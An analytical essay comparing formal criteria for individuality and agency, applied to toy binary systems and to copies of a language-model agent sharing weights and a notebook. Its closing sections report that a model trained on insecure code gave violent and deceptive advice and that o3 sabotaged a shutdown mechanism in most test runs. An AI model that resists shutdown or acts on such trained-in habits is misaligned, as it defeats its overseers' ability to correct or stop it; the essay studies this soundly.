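| {a,c} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {a,b,c} | 3 | 0 | 1 |

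The file alone is closed, because nothing else affects it. A single agent is not closed, because it is another case of the XOR rule with a random environment (A* = 0, nC = 1). The two agents without the file, {a,c}, are a mixed case. Their current states don't predict either agent's next state, but they do predict whether the two will agree, because the agents always switch together. The agents' current states therefore give one bit out of a possible two about their next states, and the file supplies the other.

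Four sets are therefore closed and carry one bit per variable. The file is an individual inside both pairs, so the pairs overlap, and each pair is an individual inside the whole. Dividing each set's score by its size makes all four equal, while subtracting a fixed amount per variable, smaller than one bit, gives the largest set the highest score.

The double test (individuality should rise and nC fall as the system grows) does not break the tie either, because each of the four closed sets is the result for some starting point. If we start from {a} and add the file, A* rises from 0 to 2 and nC falls from 1 to 0, so the test includes the file. Adding c then leaves nC at 0, so the search stops at {a,b}. A search from {c} stops at {b,c}, one from {b} stays there, and one from {a,c} ends with all three variables.

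This holds beyond the example. A set is closed whenever it contains everything its members read. If two overlapping sets have this property, so do their union and intersection. The whole system is the only such set exactly when every variable reads every other, directly or through a chain. Anything that several others read but do not change, such as a fixed file, will produce nested and overlapping candidates.

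### Theories that accept several levels

Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested, with a different environment at each level. They propose keeping every partition that meets their criteria, then checking which of biology's usual categories appear among those partitions. Overlap without nesting is stranger, but viruses come close to it because they share material with the host cell. Krakauer has called viruses "chimerical individuals".

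Free energy accounts also predict several levels of individuals. *The Markov blankets of life* argues that things with blankets can organise themselves into an ensemble with its own blanket, as cells do when they form tissues and organs. *Multiscale integration* adds that the larger blankets have the same statistical form as the smaller ones, and extends the hierarchy beyond the organism to its environment. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion computationally.

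*Answering Schrödinger's question* describes how the levels differ in timescale as well as size. Movements that serve a purpose at one level appear as fast random noise at the level above, much as the jostling of single cells averages out in the movement of a limb.

These works mostly describe nested blankets, but the three-bit system contains two agents that share one blanket. Over two steps, each agent's history reveals the file's content, because the agent switches only if the file contains 1. The two histories therefore share one bit of information. They share none once the file's content is known, so the file screens the agents from each other. An analyst who starts from either a or c will identify the file as that agent's blanket. The definition of a blanket does not determine which agent the file belongs to.

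### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness mentioned earlier, rules out both nesting and overlap. Its proponents start from experience, which they take to have definite borders. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wakes up in a bedroom and sees the scene in front of them. Their experience includes the whole scene, not just its left half, but it does not include the wall behind their head. The theory's proponents infer that whatever physically underlies an experience must also be one definite set of units. To choose the set, they apply the principle that "what exists is what exists the most".

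Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, explain how to calculate the score. They hold everything outside a candidate system fixed in its present state. Then they cut some of the connections between its parts and replace the lost signals with random ones. If the candidate's most strongly specified next state had probability p before the cut and q after it, the cut costs

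φ = p log₂(p/q).

They do a similar calculation for the cause of the candidate's present state and keep the smaller of the two results. The candidate's score is its value at the weakest cut, the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever. Cuts can be one-way, so a part may lose its outputs but keep its inputs. For a single unit, the only connection to cut is its link to itself.

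The exclusion rule admits the candidate with the highest score, discards every candidate that overlaps it, and repeats with those that remain. Marshall and colleagues applied it to an example with eight units and found three systems: a single unit with a strong link to itself (score 0.49), a loop of five units (0.12) and a pair (0.06). The loop scored higher than its subsets, the larger sets containing it and the sets that partly overlapped it. In principle the rule also selects one level of detail in space and time, so it would not admit both a brain region and the neurons that make it up.

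In the three-bit system, the file (b) affects the agents (a and c), but they don't affect it. Cutting the connection from a to b changes nothing, because no such connection exists, so {a,b} scores 0. The same reasoning gives 0 for {b,c} and for all three together. {a,c} also scores 0, because the agents don't affect each other once the file is fixed. But each bit alone scores 1, since cutting its link to itself lowers the probability of its next state from 1 to 1/2. Under this rule, the two agents and the file are therefore three separate individuals.

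This is close to the everyday description, but it comes from treating the file as a fixed background. The agents were not closed because their own states were not enough to predict how the file would affect them. Holding the file at its present value removes that uncertainty.

When every part affects the others, the rule can select a large system. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied rings in which each unit becomes 1 if it and its next two clockwise neighbours include an odd number of 1s. If a ring has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, the whole ring scores above 4 and every smaller part scores below 4. A proof-checking program verified the result. Informational closure also selects the whole ring, because only the whole ring contains every unit that its members depend on. Doubrovinski's parity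 rule, which also uses XOR, had no preferred scale on its unbounded grid.

### Ties and near-ties

When overlapping candidates tie exactly for the top score, Marshall and colleagues treat none of them as definite. The tied candidates exclude one another, and the search continues without them.

A small change to the three-bit system shows what this can do. Let each agent copy the file, and let the file become the XOR of the two agents' states, so that both now influence it:

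a' = b
c' = b
b' = a xor c

With the second agent held fixed, the first agent and the file determine each other completely, so {a,b} scores 2. By symmetry, {b,c} also scores 2. All three together score only 0.5, because the file records just the XOR of the agents' states, so two different pasts lead to the same present. The two pairs exclude each other because they have the same score and share the file. The next candidate, the set of all three, then becomes the only individual, although it scores a quarter as much as either pair.

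If the second agent misreads the file one time in a hundred, {a,b} still scores 2 but {b,c} scores less, so {a,b} is the sole maximum and the second agent belongs to no individual. If the first agent makes the errors instead, it is left out, so an error rate too small to notice in most records determines which agent is part of the individual.

The result also depends on how the theory treats the units outside a candidate. Mayeux uses a different convention that, when assessing causes, averages over the past states those units could have had. Under that convention, both pairs in this example score 0 and the three units together win without a tie, so the misreading doesn't change the winner. But Mayeux notes that integrated information can jump when the wiring changes slightly, and scores can be close. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, the winning pair scores 0.17 and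 all three units together score 0.13.

The philosophers Hedda Hassel Mørch and Eric Schwitzgebel have objected that exclusion makes a system's status as an individual depend on the systems that overlap it. If someone rewires the inputs to the third unit in that example so that the trio scores 0.18, the pair is no longer an individual, even though it still scores 0.17 and nothing inside it has changed. This fits badly with the theory's requirement that existence be intrinsic, with outside units serving only as background conditions. Schwitzgebel applied the point to people, who under the theory could lose consciousness without any change in behaviour if their society became more integrated than they were.

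Albantakis and colleagues argue that if having the highest score is the reason to count one set as a unified whole, it is equally a reason not to count overlapping sets. This is consistent, but it relies on the premise that experience has definite borders. Someone looking for organisms or colonies doesn't start from that premise, so the argument gives them no reason to deny that a cell is an individual inside an animal.

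### Integrated spatiotemporal patterns

Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani treat patterns, instead of sets of variables, as candidate individuals. A pattern is a set of values that particular variables take at particular times. A glider in the Game of Life can be a pattern even though it occupies a different set of cells at each step.

They measure how well a pattern hangs together by dividing it into parts and comparing the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the parts:

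SLI = log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

They call this specific local integration. It is positive when the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. They repeat the calculation for every division of the pattern, and the lowest value is its complete local integration. If this is above zero, every part makes the rest more probable, and they count the pattern as an entity. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, relates the idea to living things by noting that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones.

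In the three-bit system with the read-only file, the file is 0 at two successive steps with probability 1/2. The product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so the integration is 1 bit. The first agent's states at the two steps have a joint probability of 1/4, which equals the product of their separate probabilities, so the integration is 0 and the agent alone is not an entity. The agent and the file together over both steps also have a joint probability of 1/4. Their best division, for example into the agent's history and the file's history, has a product of 1/8, so the integration is 1 bit.

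The same calculation gives 1 bit for {b,c}, for all three variables and for {a,c}. The two agents count as an entity even without the file, because their tendency to switch together links their histories. Five of the seven sets therefore qualify when we follow them over both steps, all with the same score.

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, prove a theorem that explains how such overlaps arise. We divide the entire history into blocks in every possible way, calculate the integration of each division, and keep only the divisions for which every finer division has higher integration. Every block in these divisions is an entity, with single values counting trivially. In our example, one division keeps the first agent and the file together over both steps and leaves the second agent's two states as separate blocks.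 Another keeps the second agent and the file together and separates the first agent's states. Both have an integration of 1 bit, and neither is preferable. Entities overlap in the paper's own small examples for the same reason.

Whether a pattern is an entity does not depend on competing patterns, because the calculation uses only the pattern's own probability and those of its parts. If a pattern is an entity in one history, it is an entity in every history that contains it. This avoids the objection to the exclusion rule but leaves no way to choose between overlapping entities.

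In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani also explain why they don't use the scores of Krakauer and colleagues. Mutual information averages over all histories, so it divides the variables into system and environment the same way in every history. But an animal that can go left or right occupies different places in different histories, and a boundary should follow it in each. The same would apply to an agent that consults one file on some runs and another on others.

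The method requires a very large search. Three bits over two steps give 63 possible patterns, and the largest can be divided in 203 ways. Biehl and colleagues drew the gliders in their main illustration by hand because they lacked the computing power to find them by their method. They hope the measure can distinguish a glider that absorbs another from two gliders that produce a third, but they have not shown that it does.

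### A fact about the world or a choice by the observer

When a system has several candidate individuals, one response is to accept them all. A liver cell, the person it belongs to and perhaps the person's community can all be individuals at the same time. On this view, all four closed sets in the three-bit system are individuals. Two observers who record the same variables at the same intervals will find the same four sets, so finding several individuals doesn't by itself make the answer subjective.

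The other response is that the observer produces the individuals by choosing how to describe the system. Krakauer and colleagues themselves consider whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals only because people are inclined to perceive certain kinds of groups. *Answering Schrödinger's question* leans the same way about scale, treating a change of scale as a change only in the description, not in the underlying system.

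The three-bit system gives some support to this second response. Under the read-only rule, every variable returns to its original state after two steps, because an agent that switches on the first step switches back on the second. If an observer records only every second step, each bit appears to keep its own value, and the record does not reveal the agents' dependence on the file. All seven sets are then closed with one bit per variable.

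The choice of variables also matters. Suppose the observer records whether the agents agree (d = a xor c) instead of the second agent's state. This loses no information, since a and d together determine c. But d never changes, so it is closed on its own, and there are now five closed sets instead of four: {b}, {d}, {a,b}, {b,d} and {a,b,d}.

A realist can answer the point about variables better than the one about time. An experimenter can flip the second agent's state directly, but agreement has no location and can be changed only by changing one of the agents, which is a reason to prefer a, b and c. It is harder to find a physical reason to prefer one recording interval, although an interval that hides a known influence is clearly worse for studying that influence.

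There are two kinds of non-uniqueness. One description may yield several individuals because the world contains several, as with cells in bodies. If a new description of the same events changes the list, some of the list must come from the observer. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by repeating the search with other reasonable variables and intervals. Of the four original sets, {b}, {a,b} and {a,b,c} are closed under all three descriptions above, counting {a,b,d} as {a,b,c} because they contain the same information. The fourth, {b,c}, is missing from the list with d only because that description has no variable for the second agent.

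### When the question needs one number

A court deciding who caused a harm, or a company limiting how many agents may run at once, needs a count of individuals, which a list of nested and overlapping sets doesn't provide. For the two agents and their read-only file, the count depends on the rule used to count them.

| Rule for counting | What counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Closed sets, recorded every step | {b}, {a,b}, {b,c}, {a,b,c} | 4 |
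| Closed sets, recorded every second step | Every set | 7 |
| Closed sets, with d in place of c | {b}, {d}, {a,b}, {b,d}, {a,b,d} | 5 |
| Integrated patterns over two steps | {b}, {a,b}, {b,c}, {a,c}, {a,b,c} | 5 |
| Exclusion rule | {a}, {b}, {c} | 3 |
| Smallest closed set around each agent | {a,b}, {b,c} | 2 |

Only the last rule gives the number most people would give, and it does so because we specified which variables were agents. It can't discover the agents, but it is reasonable for someone who already knows what kind of thing they want to count. The count also responds to changes in the system. If both agents could write to the file as well as read it, the smallest closed set around either would contain all three variables, and the count would be one.

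Overlap also makes it wrong to add the individuals' scores. The two pairs each have an A* of 2 bits, which add up to 4, but the whole system has only 3 because the sum counts the file twice. The same mistake could affect any quantity assigned per individual, such as votes or shares of responsibility, so a rule for counting individuals must also cover the parts they share.

The exclusion rule supplies both, since it never lets two individuals share a part, but its count can change when one agent misreads a file slightly more often than another. A legal or safety threshold based on it would need a margin to keep small differences between candidates from deciding the result. The alternative is to choose a rule that suits the purpose. To find how many agents can be switched off separately, an evaluator could count the agents and ignore the file, but would treat both agents as a single group when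 asking how many could be misled by one false entry.

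## Telling an agent from a thing that merely persists

A memory cell that holds its bit has the highest organismal individuality (A*) possible for a one-bit system, yet it neither responds to its surroundings nor changes them. An analyst who searched for agents by looking for high A* would therefore find many inert objects, such as pebbles. An agent in the ordinary sense not only persists but also acts on its surroundings for some purpose.

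Some philosophers ground agency in the way living things organise themselves, and their account shows what the memory cell lacks. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) gives their most widely used definition. An agent must produce its own boundary without relying on an observer to draw it, the conditions of its existence must make some things good or bad for it, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Several formal proposals add a requirement of this kind to persistence, or replace persistence with one, and they place the boundary differently.

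### Information that a system needs to survive

Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where it is. If we swapped the birds between forests, each would keep its memories, but of the wrong forest, and more birds would starve within the year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use swaps of this kind to separate correlations that matter to a system from those that don't. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to continue existing.

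They measure how far a system still exists by its viability,

V = −H(S_τ),

where S_τ is the system's state after a time τ that the researcher chooses. Very few of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms are living bacteria. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many arrangements that little of it can fall on the living ones.

The value of the information is the viability lost when the system's initial state becomes independent of the environment's:

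ΔV = H(S_τ after scrambling) − H(S_τ).

This is close to zero for a rock, because its chance of crumbling within a year hardly depends on which field it lies in. It is also low for a hurricane over one hour, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean lasts about as long. It is high for the birds over one year.

A full scramble doesn't show which correlations the system needs, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use partial scrambles, which treat some states of the environment as the same. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that can remain without changing the system's viability.

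In one simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five locations in a row, with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about which one holds food. It moves towards the food and eats once it is within one step. Without food it eventually enters a high-entropy "death" state. The three middle locations are within reach from the start, so confusing them does not reduce the agent's viability. It only needs to distinguish between food at the left end, at the right end and in between. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent needs 1.37 bits. Scrambling all the information reduces its viability by 22.1 bits.

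The memory cell scores zero, even if its bit always matches the environment, because swapped cells keep their bits and their entropy stays the same. The weathervane also scores zero, since it turns to the wind whatever position it starts from. The measure therefore excludes both things that A* wrongly favours.

The measure also gives some odd results. Suppose S and E are always equal at the start and S' = S xor E. The next state is then always 0, but if we scramble S and E, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This single logic gate has one bit of semantic information, because the measure counts low entropy as survival, whatever produces it. If E stays fixed and we wait two steps, S returns to its starting value and the semantic information falls to zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge the related problem that the measure doesn't require a system to keep its identity, since a human and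 a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

The range of environments matters as much as the timescale. Kolchinsky and Wolpert move hurricanes only to other warm oceans. If the range also included dry land, scrambling would put some hurricanes there, where they would die out. The value of their information would then rise, even though the hurricanes themselves had not changed.

A researcher must also choose the division into system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest detecting agents automatically by searching for the division and timescale that maximise semantic information, but they leave this to future work. They also leave open which of their measures to maximise. The choice of measure matters because the amount of semantic information includes harmful bits. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it has a negative ΔV but a positive amount of semantic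 information.

Such a search would at least avoid the runaway growth of A*, because a system that includes everything has no environment and therefore zero semantic information. But it could draw the boundary too tightly. A bird's brain carries a great deal of information about the bird's body, and scrambling that information would soon kill the bird. The brain alone might therefore score higher than the whole bird, which would put the boundary inside the animal.

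### Inert, active and strange things

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston and colleagues start from things that already have a Markov blanket, which they call particles, and sort them in three ways.

| Distinction | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Inert or active | Active particles have active states, and inert ones don't |
| Conservative or dissipative | Random fluctuations affect dissipative particles only |
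| Ordinary or strange | Active states influence internal states in ordinary particles, but not in strange ones |

This classification separates the memory cell, which is inert, from anything that acts. Strange particles are the ones that resemble agents. Their actions don't directly affect their internal states, so an observer who describes those states as beliefs must include beliefs about the particle's own actions, inferred from what it senses. Friston and colleagues argue that such a particle appears to seek information and preferred outcomes.

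However, even a very simple system can be a strange particle. In the four-variable loop of perception and action from the section on steady states, the action does not directly influence the inside, so the inside and blanket form a strange particle, although they consist of only three coupled variables.

The same loop also shows that Friston and colleagues' classification can't tell an agent from its surroundings. Swapping the inside with the outside and the sensor with the action leaves the table of influences unchanged, so the outside is classified as strange just as the inside is. Semantic information can differ between the two sides because it depends on which side's survival is being considered. The classification also can't find the agent's boundary, since an analyst needs the blanket before applying it.

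### Behaviour that depends on its consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

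In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. D influences X, which influences U.

Kenton and colleagues use some interventions that set a variable for a single trial. Others change the rule that produces the variable, for example by moving the cheese or altering the ice. The experimenter keeps the new rule in place over many trials so the mouse can learn about it, then records the mouse's settled behaviour.

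| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The mouse's rule for choosing therefore depends on both the ice and the cheese. The experimenter cuts links in the chain to find out which of the two the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it stands, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. There is no link after U to cut, so the mouse's response to the cheese remains. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up.

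Kenton and colleagues call a dependence terminal if it behaves like the one on the cheese. A variable is a decision if its rule depends terminally on something else, and what it depends on is a utility. An agent is a set of decisions and utilities connected by terminal dependences. In this example the agent is {D, U}, and the mouse's position is outside it.

This boundary comes from the experiments, so no one has to propose a candidate first. But it encloses choices and goals, so it is little help in finding where the mouse's body ends. The basic procedure also takes many experiments, because it tests each ordered pair of variables with all the others held fixed. Ten variables and their ten rules make 380 pairs, and if each of the 20 had only two settings, the other 18 would have 262,144 combinations for every pair. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist.

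The memory cell is not an agent on this definition, because it holds its bit regardless of the bit's effect on the world. Neither is a thermostat, which would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. Similarly, a program that learns from rewards is an agent during training, but usually isn't one after its behaviour has been frozen. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The boundary therefore depends on how far back in time the analyst looks.

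Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents if five assumptions hold, including that every agent always chooses what is best for it and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any rule. They also assume that each agent's decisions and utilities are connected, so the method would count a person who pursues two unrelated goals as two agents. Kenton and colleagues say that no experiment of this kind could show otherwise. The method would also count two people whose choices affect a single shared utility as one agent.

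*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises three further objections. The method finds an agent in the mouse example if the model includes variables for the rules, and none if it leaves them out, although the two models describe essentially the same situation. It assumes that some variable in the model represents the agent's utility. It also gives a yes-or-no answer, while the philosophical view that inspired it treats agency as a matter of degree. The paper proposes instead to measure how accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal.

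### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to actor–critic learning, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The method identifies both as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's rating, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither has the reward as its utility, although the program as a whole learns to obtain it.

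Kenton and colleagues add that a simpler diagram with a single agent is also accurate, but they don't explain why. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain why in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* and turn the explanation into a general condition. A group is one agent if a simpler model, in which a single decision stands for the group, correctly reproduces what the group does, and if that decision responds rationally to some utility.

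To check the first requirement, the analyst matches each variable in the simple model to a set of variables in the detailed one. These sets can't overlap, and the analyst may leave some variables out. The analyst also needs one rule for translating outcomes and another for translating interventions. The simple model is valid if two routes always lead to the same result:

- intervene on the detailed model, let it settle and translate the outcome
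- translate the intervention and apply it to the simple model.

In the actor–critic case, the simple model drops the critic. Suppose that action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic rates action 0 at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and action 1 at 0.66, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the two actions' effects, the critic's ratings swap and the actor chooses action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor's choice matches that of a single reward-maximising agent for every setting of the probabilities.

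A shared goal is not enough to make two agents one. In a second example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Each agent chooses the best response to the other's choice, so the pair can stay at 0 and 0, where neither gains by switching alone. A single agent that made both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair is therefore not one agent, although the method in *Discovering Agents* would group the two decisions because they share a utility.

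The result changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the pair behaves exactly like a single agent. Whether the two are one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other, even if their goals and payoffs stay the same.

The third example has 1,000 simulated citizens in five countries, which vote on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and asked whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels. A neural network learned to translate the citizens' preferences into the countries'. The baseline always predicts that pollution stays at its old levels.

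| Voting rule | Error, one agent per country | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The country's utility then has the same form as a citizen's, so the one-agent model is exact and the remaining error comes from estimation. Under the random dictator rule, each country lets one randomly chosen citizen decide.

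The good results are weaker evidence than they look. In the simple model, country c pollutes at the level

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q,

where Q is the world total, δ_c is the country's aversion to it and α_c is its appetite for polluting. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated δ_c in advance for each country, and the network was free to choose α_c for every set of citizens' preferences. But for any pollution levels whatsoever, setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) makes them the outcome of the simple model. Some fitting set of countries therefore exists under any voting rule that always gives the same result for the same preferences. The random dictator rule fails because its result also depends on the draw. A stricter test would fix one country's pollution by hand and check whether the others respond as the fitted model predicts.

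Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent whose behaviour adapts if none of the rules governing its members ever changes in response to anything else. This holds provided that the simple model keeps all the distinctions in what the group observes. A group of memory cells is therefore not such an agent, however many cells it contains.

A model that is too coarse can make a device seem to change its behavior when its rule is the same. Suppose a device always acts at 1 degree and never at 2, but the model records both temperatures as "cold". If the weather shifts from mostly 1 degree to mostly 2, the device will seem to act less often in the cold.

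The definition is also too broad. If an agent's utility is constant, every choice is equally good, so any behaviour counts as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. This excludes the memory cell, but if we allow a constant utility, it still admits anything whose behaviour varies, including the weathervane with a wind whose pattern can change the vane's rule. The analyst has to require a utility that rules out some behaviour.

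The method doesn't search for groups either. In the voting example the analysts supplied the five countries, and nobody tested whether some other grouping of the thousand citizens would predict pollution better. The models also describe only equilibrium behaviour, so they miss groups whose members keep adjusting to one another without settling. Jørgensen and colleagues sketch how one might apply the condition to groups of language-model agents but haven't tried it.

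## Shared weights, shared context and shared memory

Whether a group of language-model agents behaves as one agent depends partly on what its members share, which can include weights, starting text, and a memory they read and write. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a home network, and the agent starts sixteen copies of itself with the same instructions. The seventeen work on different parts of the problem and record their findings in one notebook, a file they can all read and change. Arbel and colleagues use a more complex version of this example to ask how many agents there are.

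### Weights

In the notation for coupled systems, the weights are part of the update rule, not the state, so the copies are seventeen systems that follow the same rule. Because the weights don't change during a record of one household, they can't make one copy's state predict another's.

Shared weights can produce mutual information between copies of a model when a record pools several models. Suppose half of all households use a model that always restarts the router first, and the other half use one that always checks the cables first. Across all households, one copy's first move gives one bit of information about the first move of another copy in the same household. Within any single household it gives none, because the first move never varies. The bit reflects the copies' common origin, as when identical twins raised apart have the same eye colour.

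If an experimenter rewrites one copy's context, the other sixteen are unaffected. Editing the weights on a server would change every copy running there, but the copies can't edit their own weights while they run, so they can't affect one another this way. As with exact copies in cellular automata, the similarity of these copies doesn't show that changing one would change the others.

Training is the exception, because developers may train the next version of a model on records of what many agents did, and one agent's behaviour can then alter the rule that all later copies follow. Suppose each of seventeen records shows one of two habits at random, and training gives the new weights whichever habit is more common. One record decides the outcome only if the other sixteen split eight to eight, which happens 20% of the time, so it provides only 0.03 bits of information about the new weights.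 With three records, each would provide 0.19 bits. An observer who takes a reading every minute would see fixed weights and separate agents, while one who takes a reading after each round of training would see a weakly coupled system.

Each record may have only a small influence, but it can change behavior on unrelated tasks. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed anti-human views and gave violent and deceptive advice in answer to questions unrelated to code. Bad habits in some agents' records could therefore change how later copies behave on tasks that those agents never performed.

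### The starting text as a common cause

Suppose the copies are instructed to favor speed in half of all households and low cost in the other half, and every copy complies. All 136 pairs of copies are then perfectly correlated across households, even if no copy has opened the notebook. The instructions are a common cause, so the correlation disappears when an analyst conditions on them.

An analyst who doesn't record the instructions can mistake this correlation for coupling. Suppose the record contains only whether the latest action of each of two copies favoured speed or cost, and each action independently matches the instructions 90% of the time. A copy's latest action then gives 0.32 bits of information about its next one. The other copy's latest action adds 0.09 bits, because it is further evidence of what the instructions were. The double test would join the two copies, because including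 the second copy in the system raises A* and reduces nC from 0.09 to 0. But replacing the second copy's action would not change the first copy's next action.

The 0.32 bits of apparent memory in each copy also come from the shared instructions. Once those instructions are known, a copy's latest action gives no further information about its next one.

The analyst can avoid the mistake by recording the instructions and conditioning on them, or by comparing only households with the same instructions. Even then, a later event can be a new common cause, such as a router failure that every copy reacts to. The correlation from the starting text may weaken as each copy's context fills with material from its own task. But if the copies all keep adding to one conversation, that text is a shared memory, even if people call it a context.

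### A notebook that the copies read and write

The notebook is the only one of the three that lets a change to one running copy reach another directly. Let a be the first copy's state, c the second copy's and n the notebook's, each one bit. Suppose the first copy makes a new random finding at every step, the notebook records it one step later, and the second copy adopts what the notebook says one step after that:

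n' = a
c' = n.

If an experimenter flips a, c is different two steps later. An analyst who records only the two agents and looks one step ahead would miss this, because after one step the finding is still in the notebook. The table compares this case with the two copies that only had the same instructions. It shows how many bits of information one copy's current state adds to a prediction of the other's future state when the other's current state is already known.

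| | Same instructions, no notebook | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.09 | 0 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.09 | 1 |
| Result of changing one copy | No effect on the other | The other changes after two steps |

Looking one step ahead gives the wrong answer in both cases. Recording the notebook as a third variable would reveal the coupling. Here a longer interval would also reveal it, but would not remove the false coupling.

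Sharing a file doesn't always couple the agents. If the copies only read it, it acts as a common cause, like the file in the three-bit system. If the first copy only writes and the second only reads, influence runs in one direction. The coupling also depends on whether the reader acts on what it reads. Deleting a note doesn't undo its effect on a copy that has already read it, because the text is still in that copy's context.

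### Counting by goals

Influence between copies does not by itself determine how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues take a different approach to counting, which separates thin from thick identification. Thin identification connects each action of an AI system to a responsible human. In the notebook case, this means tracing all seventeen copies to one user, without having to count them. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that did wrong.

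They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the division matters. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is satisfied if either of them gets what she wants. Anna would then happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty pursued their aims, so the law would have to treat them as one agent and punish both.

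The general principle is to look for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By this test, the seventeen copies are one agent if they all want a faster network and none cares which of them achieves it, but seventeen agents if each wants only its own part to succeed. Either could be true of copies that share weights and a notebook. Two companies' agents could be tightly coupled by negotiating through a shared document while pursuing opposite goals, and copies with no contact could share one goal. Counting by goals can therefore give more agents than measures of coupling do, or fewer.

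Arbel and colleagues also draw on John Locke's idea that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the characteristic way. This test gives a different result for copies with the same goals but separate memories. If copy three knows the router's password and copy nine can't use that knowledge, their beliefs don't interact as one thinker's would. A notebook that both consult brings them closer to passing Locke's test without changing their shared goal.

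Arbel and colleagues consider thick identification an unsolved technical problem and propose a legal device, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, using a digital certificate to authorise each of its actions. If the seventeen copies acted under one certificate, the law would treat them as one entity, however they were related.

They expect the legal boundary to come to match the boundary of shared goals. An A-corp would hold money and computing power, so the systems in charge would have a reason to give access only to systems that share their goals, and A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. But AI managers, instead of courts, would then have to recognise shared goals, and they too would have to infer them from behaviour. Competition between A-corps doesn't need anyone to recognise shared goals, but it works only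 if bad choices are costly and there is time for badly run A-corps to fail, which seems doubtful for copies that exist for twenty minutes.

The choice of unit already affects what companies do. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models might otherwise act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues note that this helps only if the goals belong to the weights. In the notebook case, preserving the weights would keep the rule that all seventeen followed but lose their contexts and the notebook.

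Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the warning may simply have made shutdown sound worse, so the result is weak evidence about where such a model's boundary lies.

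### The model, the running copy and the thread

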